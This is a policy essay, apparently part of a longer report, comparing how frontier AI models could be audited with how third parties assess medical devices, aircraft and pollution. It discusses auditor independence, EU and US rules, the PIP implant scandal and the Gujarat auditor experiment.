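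AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. It became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have set minimum standards for any AI audit required by state law. A registry helps developers and regulators find qualified auditors and lets the state exclude bad ones. In a voluntary audit, however, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the two can agree on who will see the report.

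Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so developers there will not be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor. But the requirement does not make auditors financially independent, because developers will normally choose and pay them unless the state appoints them or sets up a common fund. State officials will learn much more from the full report than from a summary.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each of the six companies chooses and pays its own external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so it gives regulators no legal right to read the auditor's report or act on a bad result.

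Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has called for stricter rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, with a power to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. The Assembly committee's analysis also describes a more detailed framework from the company, which would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them and give it access to their most capable models and an unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims. The public would learn more than under California's law, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

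## The case for dividing the work by risk

A regulator can use different kinds of assessor for different jobs. Reading a developer's emergency plan takes different skills and access from probing a model's internal workings to see whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine industries, make the fullest case for splitting the work. They would give public bodies a direct part in the most dangerous and secret tests, and leave most of the rest to private auditors under public oversight.

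### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues looked for industries that governments class as critical infrastructure and that innovate quickly, then picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the regimes are American. The ninth, which covers large online platforms, is European. They rated each industry high, medium or low on several conditions, using whatever public figures came closest. Five conditions matter most to their argument:

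- Risk uncertainty is how poorly people understand the dangers. The ratings depend on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
- Harm to third parties comes from the UK government's National Risk Register, which estimates how likely and how severe various disasters are.
- Verification cost is the effort needed to check an auditee's claims. It is high if assessors must try the product in real use, and low if a simulation will do.
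- Information sensitivity depends on how tightly government rules restrict access to facts about the product.
- Market concentration is high when a few firms dominate. The measure is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares.

They use "criticality" for everything on this list except market concentration. The table gives their ratings as numbers (3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low). It also gives the simple average of the five ratings and lists the tasks in which public bodies take part.

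| Regime | Uncertainty | Harm to others | Verification cost | Sensitivity | Concentration | Average | Public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | All three tasks |
| Aircraft certification | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | All three tasks |
| Medical software | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | All three tasks |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | All three tasks |
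| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | Two of the three |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | Developing the rules |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | Developing the rules |
| Credit ratings of securities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | Developing the rules |
| Listed companies' annual reports | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | Developing the rules |

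At the top of the table, public bodies help develop the method, collect the evidence and judge it. At the bottom, they write rules and leave the audits to others.

### An aircraft and a radio device

An airliner is expensive to check because assessors inspect sites and test the aircraft in the conditions it will fly in. Export controls restrict information about aircraft electronics. In the risk register, the chance of a collision is below 0.2%, but the impact is rated "significant". Market concentration is also rated high, although that rating is for airlines, not the aircraft manufacturers that certification deals with.

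Even the Federal Aviation Administration, the leading example of public assessment, relies partly on outsiders. It has delegated parts of the job to individuals and organizations, which some of its staff oversee. Hadfield and Clark thought that, before the 737 MAX crashes, the agency had too little money to supervise this arrangement.

Radio-frequency devices, such as wireless routers, are at the other end. The risk register lists no disaster they might cause. The relevant standards are numerous but settled, with 405 in the main international series and only 21 more in draft. A laboratory can test a device without monitoring it in everyday use. There are also too many devices, of too many types, for the Federal Communications Commission to examine each one itself, which helps explain why it leaves the audits to private firms.

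To explain why private parties do most of the work on radio devices, Stein and colleagues write that the audit information is less sensitive. But in their appendix they rate its sensitivity "high", the same as for aircraft, because of export controls. If the appendix is right, American regulators already let private firms handle sensitive information about some products, and secrecy alone is a weaker reason to use public employees.

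### The three-step logic

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for deciding who should carry out a given audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the claims costly to verify, or the information sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or a private auditor that a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the auditee is acceptable only when people understand the risks well and the test is standardized.
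2. Ask who has the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them up. A large number of audits favours private firms, provided they do not need sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Independence comes before efficiency in this procedure, so an agency can be the right choice for a critical audit even if it is slower than a private firm. Speed and cost matter more for a routine audit, such as a radio test.

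The first step accepts either agency staff or an appointed private auditor. A regulator could therefore follow the procedure without its own employees ever testing a model, as long as developers did not pick the auditors.

### Who would do what for frontier AI

By this logic, who should audit an AI system depends on the kind of audit. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need white-box access or gray-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box. In one such test, assessors try to draw out a dangerous ability by building extensive tools around the model or analysing its internals. A team might combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

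Private auditors would handle most governance audits, which examine matters such as a company's risk management and who is responsible for what. They would also do most security audits, which test how well the company protects its models and data from intruders. Other industries have mature methods for both. Private auditors could also run benchmarks that need only black-box access, because these reveal little sensitive information and auditors could compete to improve them. The public body would accredit the auditors, set quality standards and penalize bad work.

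The small number of likely audits supports giving the critical tests to a public body. Stein and colleagues assume a market of six developers, two with 25% each and four with 12.5% each. The Herfindahl index is then 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above their threshold of 1,000 for a concentrated market. Because there are so few developers and leading models are so expensive to train, a public body might manage these tests even if it works slowly. It would still need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States.

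The division could also change over time. In several of the industries, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardized guidelines. Private auditors could then take over work that officials had done. On this view, an agency should test frontier models now partly so that it can later hand private auditors the tests that have become routine.

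Some audits are hard to assign to either private firms or the government. Suppose biologists question a model through its public interface to see whether it gives useful help with a weapon. They need no inside access, so a rule based on access would assign the test to private auditors. But the risk is critical and the answers may be too dangerous to publish, so a rule based on harm or secrecy would assign it to the government. Security audits raise a similar problem, because an auditor who finds a way to steal a model has learned something very sensitive. Stein and colleagues describe security audits as sensitive at one point, yet assign most of them to private firms. Their procedure works better if a regulator applies it to each audit separately instead of treating the general allocation as fixed.

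In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a later paper with several of the same contributors, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues take this more detailed approach to one task, developing the tests. They consider four arrangements: a government institute does the work, it hires experts to help, a funder pays outsiders to work independently, or the AI company does it. Where both companies and outside evaluators have poor incentives to prevent a serious risk, they want accountable public bodies to play a bigger part. But if harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, they say whoever can build one fastest should do so.

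Private firms cannot easily do large-scale work with classified material, and in some areas of national security they cannot work with the most sensitive material at all. But Thurnherr and colleagues think much of the work on biological tests needs no clearance, because a test can measure how well a model explains a laboratory method or solves a practical problem without using secret information. A government could write the classified part itself and let outsiders write the rest.

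Reserving inside-access tests for government bodies creates a problem for countries without frontier developers. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) adopt much of the same division of work. They point out that a government institute may be able to run tests requiring deep access and security clearance only on models developed in its own country. Regulators in other countries would have to rely on results from a foreign government, which may be independent of the developer but still want its national industry to succeed.

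### How much the comparison can support

Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes work well, so their recommendation depends heavily on an assumption. Following the economist Claude Ménard, they suppose that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. This is reasonable, but public bodies may dominate aircraft certification because of a political decision long ago, or because the right engineers happened to work for the government. Stein and colleagues accept that such history shapes regimes.

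The pattern is also fairly weak in the middle of the table. Four industries have an average rating of 2.0. Public bodies take part in every task for medical software and online platforms, but they only write the rules for cybersecurity in the power grid. A regulator could not tell from an industry's average which example to follow.

Some of the measures are doubtful as well. The rating for verification cost is based on the audit rules, so an agency that demands test flights raises the score that is supposed to explain its large role. Long technical standards count as a sign of uncertainty, but they could equally mean that engineers understand the product well. The authors admit that their cut-offs between high, medium and low are somewhat arbitrary.

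AI's rating is too uncertain to settle the matter. On the study's overall average, which also counts public interest in the industry and the rarity of the skills required, AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Six of the nine industries fall inside that range, from the power grid at 1.86 to nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66. The most uncertain rating is for harm to third parties, which could be low or high for AI. AI will resemble nuclear power to someone who expects frontier models to cause catastrophes, but to others it may resemble an industry with mostly private audits. The comparison cannot show which view is right, and the authors make their recommendation conditional on policymakers sharing their view of the risks.

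Parts of the recommendation still hold because they never depended on the ranking. If a test uses classified knowledge, the assessor needs clearance in any industry. The auditee should not choose the auditor if an error could kill people who had no say in the choice. Direct public testing is also more practical for frontier AI than for radio devices because there are few frontier developers. These are good reasons to treat the most dangerous tests differently, but they support independent appointment more strongly than they support using government employees. They also provide little evidence about whether private firms would do governance and security audits well. That part of the recommendation rests mainly on the observation that private firms already do similar work elsewhere.

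### The EU AI Act as a division of labour

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already sets out a division of this kind, with different assessors for different systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, adjusted the division and postponed much of it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

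| Type of AI | Who assesses or supervises it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Developers carry out the duties; the Commission supervises them | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems | The developer assesses its own system | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems | The law can require a notified body | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
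| High-risk AI in regulated products | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

A notified body is an organization that an EU member state has designated to certify that products comply with EU law, usually for a fee paid by the manufacturer. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Of the stand-alone systems, the amended law gives notified bodies only biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces. Developers assess the rest themselves.

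In the European Union, who assesses AI in a product depends on the laws that already cover that product. A medical device may need assessment by a notified body whether or not it contains AI, but adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically create that requirement. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer show compliance by following recognized European standards, the manufacturer can still do so after adding the AI.

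The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that too. A company that built a face-recognition system on its own model could therefore deal with the Commission, while a smaller competitor using someone else's model would go to a notified body.

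Like the scheme that Stein and colleagues propose, the Act puts a public authority in charge of the most general and uncertain technology. It sorts the remaining systems mainly by what they are for and which product laws already cover them, whereas Stein and colleagues sort them by how severe and well understood the risk is and what the assessor needs to see. A hiring system can harm many applicants who never chose it, and the standards for testing it are late. Under the three-step logic, those facts would count against letting even an auditor of the company's choice judge the system, but the Act lets the company judge it itself. The match is only partial even for general-purpose models, because under the three-step logic public bodies would help run the critical tests, while the Act places the duties on developers and has the Commission enforce them.

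Europe's delays also show that a law can assign work to assessors who are not yet ready to do it. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that run the system. Hanane Taidi, head of the TIC Council, a trade body for independent assessors, told Euronews (2025) that until those authorities existed, "Conformity Assessment Bodies cannot be notified". The European Commission cited missing standards and the slow designation of authorities and assessors as reasons for changing the timetable. It wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. The Parliament and the Council rejected that condition and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

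The rules will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are unfinished. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the European Union conditionally lets notified bodies approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act by the time most manufacturers have to use them.

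## How accredited reviewers work for medical devices

The United States has let private organizations review some medical devices since 1996. The European Union relies on such organizations, called notified bodies, for all but the lowest-risk devices. An American reviewer only makes a recommendation to the FDA, which decides whether the device can go on sale, while a notified body issues the certificate itself, even for a heart valve or a breast implant.

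### The law behind the American program

The FDA began with a voluntary pilot covering 30 types of class II (moderate-risk) devices and every class I (low-risk) device that still needed a review. The FDA's current guidance, *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization* (2024), dates the pilot to August 1, 1996. Congress expanded the pilot and gave it a legal basis in November 1997, in what is now section 523 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

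The program covers only one route to market, the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no new questions about safety and effectiveness. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way, and about half of the 510(k) applications it receives are eligible for outside review, according to its overview for manufacturers, *510(k) Third Party Review Program*.

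Congress seems to have expected outside reviewers to handle a large share of this work. According to the legislative notes in *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the part of the US Code that contains section 523, one trigger for ending the original program was a notice to Congress that the FDA had decided at least 35% of eligible applications with the help of outside reviewers. The program would have ended four years after that notice. In 2002 Congress replaced this rule with a fixed end date, which it has since extended several times, most recently to October 1, 2027.

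### Which devices outsiders may review

Section 523 reserves class III devices, the riskiest, for the FDA's own staff, along with devices that have no predicate and those on the agency's fast track for breakthrough products. Accredited reviewers also cannot handle permanent implants or devices that sustain or support life unless the FDA makes an exception, which it must justify in detail on public health grounds.

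For other class I and class II devices, the FDA decides type by type. Besides the risk, it considers:

- how well people understand the device, since new technology may rule it out;
- whether the reviewer can see the necessary information, some of which may be another company's secret;
- whether the review needs several kinds of expertise, as it would for complex clinical data or a product that combines a device with a drug;
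- whether devices already on sale have shown signs of a safety problem.

The agency can end a device type's eligibility for outside review. It did so for duodenoscopes, the flexible tubes that doctors pass through the mouth to examine the small intestine, after finding safety problems with how hospitals cleaned them for reuse. A manufacturer also cannot take a device to an outside reviewer if it has already applied for clearance of that device and failed to get it.

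### Becoming a reviewer and losing the status

An accredited reviewer must be an independent organization with no ownership or financial ties to any device manufacturer, supplier or vendor. It cannot design, make, promote or sell devices. It must keep applicants' information secret, stop employees from working on devices in which they have a financial interest, and publish a yearly report on how well it followed the rules on financial conflicts.

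The FDA must answer an application for accreditation within 60 days. Accreditation lasts three years and covers particular kinds of device. During that time the agency has to visit the reviewer periodically and audit its performance.

The FDA's *Training Curriculum for Third-Party Reviewers* takes about 24 hours and consists mostly of recorded presentations. A reviewer of X-ray systems takes a 34-minute device-specific course. The FDA says the content resembles the training its own reviewers receive, but agency staff can also ask colleagues and consult earlier review files. To make up for some of this, the agency expects outside organizations to hire people who already have the relevant technical background.

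If a reviewer breaks the rules or threatens public health, the FDA can suspend or withdraw its accreditation after notifying it and offering an informal hearing. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew the accreditation of Accelerated Device Approval Services. The firm had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of the person who was supposed to do the final check on its reviews. It had also misled a client about its communications with the agency.

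The manufacturer chooses the reviewer, negotiates the price and pays the reviewer directly, so this is an auditee-pays arrangement. The manufacturer pays the FDA no fee for that application. Section 523 requires the agency to offer each manufacturer a choice of at least two accredited reviewers.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell a new surgical mask, a type of product that is usually eligible. It could apply to the FDA directly, but it decides to use an accredited reviewer. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the application then goes through these steps:

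1. The reviewer confirms that the mask is eligible and that its own accreditation covers masks. It also checks that the company has not already shown the application to another reviewer. The FDA calls the search for the reviewer most likely to say yes "forum shopping", and expects reviewers to report it.
2. The reviewer assigns a product specialist to lead the work, and a separate final reviewer who will check it.
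3. The specialist looks up the relevant standards, the FDA's public summary of the predicate mask, and any recalls or injury reports for similar products.
4. If something is unclear, the specialist sends the FDA one or two focused questions, along with a proposed answer. The agency aims to reply to the reviewer within two business days, and any of its specialist divisions that receives the question aims to respond within seven calendar days.
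5. The specialist compares the mask with its predicate and examines the test results. If the evidence has gaps, the reviewer asks the company to fill them. It must not help the company write the application.
6. The specialist writes a memo explaining how the mask works, what evidence the company supplied and why that evidence is or is not good enough. After checking the memo, the final reviewer sends the FDA the whole application with a recommendation.
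7. The FDA has 30 days to decide. If it needs more information, it asks the reviewer and stops the clock until the answer arrives.
8. The FDA sends its decision to the reviewer, which passes it on to the company.

All communication between the company and the agency goes through the reviewer, so the company cannot settle the matter with agency staff without the reviewer's knowledge. The reviewer works mostly from documents. The guidance recommends contacting the FDA early when a familiar kind of device includes new technology, such as added AI.

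### What the records show

The best recent figures are in FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, which covers October 2022 (the start of the agency's fiscal 2023) to March 2026.

| Fiscal year | Applications accepted | Found equivalent | Found not equivalent | Decisions within 30 FDA days | Average days from reviewer's receipt to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 64 | 4 | 87% | 158 |
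| 2024 | 68 | 60 | 1 | 84% | 149 |
| 2025 | 67 | 51 | 4 | 71% | 141 |
| 2026 (first half) | 43 | 28 | 0 | 90% | 106 |

The remaining applications were still pending or had ended without a ruling on equivalence, usually because they were withdrawn. The figures for 2026 look better than they should because 15 of that year's 43 applications had no decision yet, and the slowest of these will raise the average once they are decided.

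Outside reviewers handled 67 applications in fiscal 2025. That is about 2% of the roughly 3,000 devices the FDA clears each year, or 4% to 5% of the half that are eligible for outside review. Their share peaked at 9.3% of 510(k) applications in 2008.

In fiscal 2025 the average application spent 101 days with the outside reviewer, including time spent answering the FDA's questions, and 41 days with the FDA. The 101 days also include the time manufacturers took to fix problems, so a slow application does not necessarily mean a slow reviewer. The report does not compare these applications with those for similar devices that went straight to the FDA, so it cannot show whether the program saves manufacturers time.

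Nine organizations are accredited, but two of them receive almost all the applications. Regulatory Technology Services received 162 of the 255 applications in the table, and Third Party Review Group received 82. The other seven received 11 between them over three and a half years. In principle, a manufacturer can choose among several reviewers, but few of them have much recent practice.

The reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 cases that had closed by March 2026. The FDA cleared 203 of these devices and found nine not equivalent, and the other 21 applications ended in some other way. Reviewers may have been too generous, perhaps because the manufacturers were paying them. But a reviewer can also keep asking for better evidence until an application is ready, and a manufacturer that cannot supply it may give up before the FDA sees anything. The report does not count applications abandoned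 at that stage, so its figures do not prove that reviewers approve everything.

The FDA's final decision has some effect. In nine of the 212 cases in which it ruled on equivalence (about 4%), the agency refused a device that the outside reviewer considered ready. Those devices would have reached the market if the reviewer had made the final decision.

There is no published figure for how often FDA staff repeat a review. The agency asked for more information 64 times in the 233 closed cases, or about once for every four applications. The rate of requests is only a rough guide to how often staff repeat reviews, because a request may concern one missing test, and staff can redo a whole review without asking for anything.

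The performance report has no data on recalls or injuries. Even if it did, there would be too few cases to detect anything but a very large difference between agency and outside reviewers. Over the decade to 2017, about 0.8% of devices cleared through the 510(k) route had a recall of the most serious kind. At that rate, one would expect only one or two such recalls among the 203 devices that the FDA cleared after outside review.

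### Why so few manufacturers use it

At a meeting on November 20, 2025, FDA and industry representatives discussed two problems with the program. According to the minutes (FDA, 2025), the agency's routine re-review may limit the program's value to manufacturers and the staff time it saves. Individual reviewers also see too few devices of any one type to gain the experience they need for high-quality reviews.

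These problems reinforce each other. A reviewer who rarely sees a type of device is more likely to write a weak memo, and FDA staff then have to redo the review. The manufacturer has paid for a private review and still waited for a public one, so it may apply directly to the FDA next time, which would give the reviewer even less practice.

The FDA has been trying for years to stop routinely re-reviewing the work of outside reviewers. In September 2018 it published a plan under which, within three years, almost no device from the program would need substantial re-review, as Medtech Insight's *Third-Party Review* reported at the time. The agency's March 2020 guidance had the same aim. A draft agreement between the FDA and industry for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 still lists ending routine re-review as an objective. The draft includes access for outside reviewers to redacted memos from earlier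 reviews, retraining based on audit results, and a process for telling reviewers when the agency's expectations change.

Price may also matter. The FDA gives small companies a large discount on its own fee, but a private reviewer can charge them whatever the two sides agree on. Small companies might pay extra for advice on preparing an application, but an accredited reviewer is not allowed to act as their consultant. The ban protects the reviewer's independence, but it also rules out a service that might have attracted inexperienced manufacturers.

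### What the 2024 guidance changed

The FDA's November 2024 guidance replaced the 2020 version. It explains more fully how reviewers can consult the FDA early and what their memos should contain. It also clarifies the conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers' personnel, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on 510(k) third-party reviews* (Eglovitch, 2024).

The largest addition to the guidance covers emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, so many companies sought emergency authorization for diagnostic tests that the FDA hired an outside organization, which was not an accredited 510(k) reviewer, to review more than 100 of the requests. The agency generally gave the contractor familiar kinds of tests and had its own staff review those with new uses, such as home testing. The guidance sets out how the FDA could use outside reviewers in another emergency. In most cases the agency, not the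 manufacturer, would choose the reviewer for each request.

In *FDA's Third Party Review Program is Ready for the Next Pandemic*, Adrienne Lenz (2024), a device regulation specialist, was disappointed that the rest of the guidance made no meaningful change likely to make manufacturers use the ordinary program more. The FDA had suggested that outside reviewers could help with a wave of applications for tests that laboratories develop themselves, but in 2025 a federal court struck down the rule requiring those applications. The number of 510(k) applications in the program went from 68 to 67 in the first fiscal year after the guidance. There were 43 in the following six months, which suggests some growth, though half a year is too short to be sure.

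### How Europe certifies high-risk devices

In Europe, notified bodies certify moderate-risk and high-risk medical devices, and no agency approves individual devices as the FDA does. The manufacturer hires a notified body, which examines its technical documents and quality system. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the European Union. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can act against dangerous products, but they do not normally decide whether a particular device may go on sale.

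European notified bodies have much more power than American accredited reviewers. They can certify permanent implants and life-supporting devices, and nobody has to confirm each decision.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made silicone breast implants. It had permission to use medical-grade gel, but for years it filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Perhaps 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

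The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It assessed PIP's quality system and implant design, and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on finished implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told investigators that his staff had hidden the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

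Comparing PIP's purchases with its production might have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French officials discovered the industrial silicone when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

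By then PIP was insolvent, so many women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that TÜV should have looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court ruled that national law determines when a notified body that fails in its duties owes patients compensation.

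National courts have reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017 because TÜV had had no reason for suspicion. A German health insurer also sued TÜV to recover the cost of its members' operations. In 2020, the same court accepted in the insurer's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine what TÜV had done. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years before an appeal court in Paris held TÜV liable in 2021.

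The PIP case shows that a certificate is worth little if the assessor never checks the manufacturer's documents against the product. It does not show that TÜV, the notified body, was lenient because PIP paid it. PIP deliberately deceived TÜV, and a public agency that made only announced visits and read only the files PIP gave it could have missed the fraud too. One scandal also cannot show how often notified bodies make mistakes, since they have certified a vast number of devices.

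### Stricter rules and a shortage of assessors

The European Union responded with stricter checks, most of which are now in its Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. A notified body must audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must also visit unannounced and test samples. For the riskiest devices, it must check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products, which directly addresses PIP's fraud.

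The regulation also tightened control over the notified bodies. They had to apply for designation again, and experts from the Commission and other member states took part in assessing them. For certain high-risk devices, including class III implants, a notified body has to send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent panel of experts. If the panel criticizes the assessment, the notified body can still certify the device, but it has to explain why it did not follow the panel's advice.

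These changes increased the work for each device while the number of notified bodies fell. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published in January 2023. Thousands of older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that had no known fault.

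In March 2023 legislators allowed many higher-risk devices with older certificates to stay on sale until the end of 2027, and many lower-risk ones until the end of 2028, if their manufacturers met certain conditions. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that new certificates should no longer expire automatically after five years. Notified bodies would instead review devices at intervals that depend on the risk. This would save work, but a certificate could remain valid for longer without a full reassessment.

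### Why outside review can work for ordinary devices

The predicate makes the American reviewer's job much narrower. The reviewer of a new mask only has to identify how it differs from the earlier one and judge whether the differences matter, because the FDA already decided how much risk was acceptable when it allowed the earlier mask on sale. The comparison works less well if each new device differs slightly from the last, since many small changes can produce something very unlike the original. It doesn't work at all for a product with no close predecessor, which is why the FDA keeps such devices for its own staff.

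Written standards further limit the reviewer's discretion. The FDA recognizes almost 1,500 of them for medical devices, with tests for properties such as sterility and electrical safety. Two competent reviewers who apply the same test should usually reach the same answer, and agency staff can check a reviewer's memo without repeating the review. But the standards do not cover everything. FDA staff may change what they expect from a type of device before they update the guidance, which is one reason outside reviewers need to contact them early.

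The eligibility restrictions limit the harm from a mistake. A faulty mask can hurt people, but the manufacturer can recall it and hospitals can throw it away. By contrast, surgeons had to operate again to remove PIP's implants. The FDA can also take a whole type of device out of the program when injuries or recalls suggest a problem, as it did with duodenoscopes. This only works if people notice the harm and connect it to the device soon enough.

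The FDA's final decision protects patients from a reviewer that is careless or too eager to please its client, but staff have to spend time on every application. The program saves the agency almost no time if staff repeat each review in full, but if they accept every recommendation without reading the memo, the reviewer effectively makes the decision, as a notified body does in Europe. The FDA has looked for a balance since the 1990s. It has stopped some devices that outside reviewers would have cleared, but few manufacturers use the program, so it has not relieved the agency of much work.

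## Does payment by the assessed company distort findings?

Supporters of agency assessment fear that hiding a client's fault will often be cheaper for a private auditor than reporting it. Economists have tested this in other industries, including pollution control, bond ratings and vehicle inspection.

### What the auditor stands to lose

As in the argument from conflict of interest, F is a client's future profit to the auditor, q the chance that a fail drives the client away, p the chance that a false pass comes to light, and L the loss that follows, now at today's value. Honest reporting pays when

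p × L > q × F.

Supporters of licensed auditors rely mainly on the threat of losing the licence. An auditor without a licence loses all its clients, so if it has n clients of equal value, L equals n × F. Dividing both sides by F gives

p × n > q.

The value of each client cancels out of the inequality because higher fees raise the value of the licence and the loss from a departing client in the same proportion. The number of clients, however, matters a great deal. If clients that fail an assessment leave half the time, an auditor with 40 clients has reason to be honest once the chance of a false pass being detected is above 1.25%. For an auditor with only three clients, as a frontier AI auditor could easily have, that chance must be above about 17%.

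The table uses invented figures. Each client is worth $2 million in future profit, and a client that chose its auditor has a 50% chance of leaving if it fails the audit. The chance of detecting a false pass is 5%, or 25% if the regulator orders backchecks, which are independent repeats of part of the audit.

| Situation | Expected loss from an honest fail | Expected loss from a false pass | More profitable choice |
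|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clients that choose their auditor | $1 million | $4 million | Honest fail |
| 3 clients that choose their auditor | $1 million | $0.3 million | False pass |
| 3 clients that choose their auditor, with backchecks | $1 million | $1.5 million | Honest fail |
| 3 clients, random assignment | $0 | $0.3 million | Honest fail |
| 3 clients, random assignment with backchecks | $0 | $1.5 million | Honest fail |

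Random assignment makes honesty more profitable for the small auditor, but only by $0.3 million, so the client could still offer a bribe large enough to outweigh it. If proper testing costs $0.5 million and nobody is likely to notice that the auditor skipped it, a made-up pass is also more profitable. With backchecks, skipping the tests would still save the auditor $0.5 million, but at an expected loss of $1.5 million.

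Having many clients also helps less if they talk to each other. Suppose that failing one client gives the auditor a reputation for strictness, which creates a 50% chance that all 40 clients leave. An honest fail then costs the auditor an expected $40 million, compared with $4 million for a false pass.

The model leaves out professional pride and lawsuits. It also assumes that any false report is deliberate. Some psychologists think auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial even if they try. If so, better incentives might achieve little.

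### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with a large textile industry and some of the country's most polluted rivers. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required certain highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney emissions. The firm sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

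The scheme already had safeguards against lenient auditors. The board certified audit teams and had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But officials thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Plants in the ordinary market paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

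Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them in a treatment group, where four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
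2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

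The bonus in the second year rewarded accuracy, not the number of violations an auditor found, so an auditor whose plants had no violations could still earn it. This avoids the weakness that Bova and colleagues found in bounties.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks in the control group, where plants still chose and paid their auditors. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors had cheated by reporting readings just below the limit, which made plants look compliant without drawing attention to them. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the backchecks.

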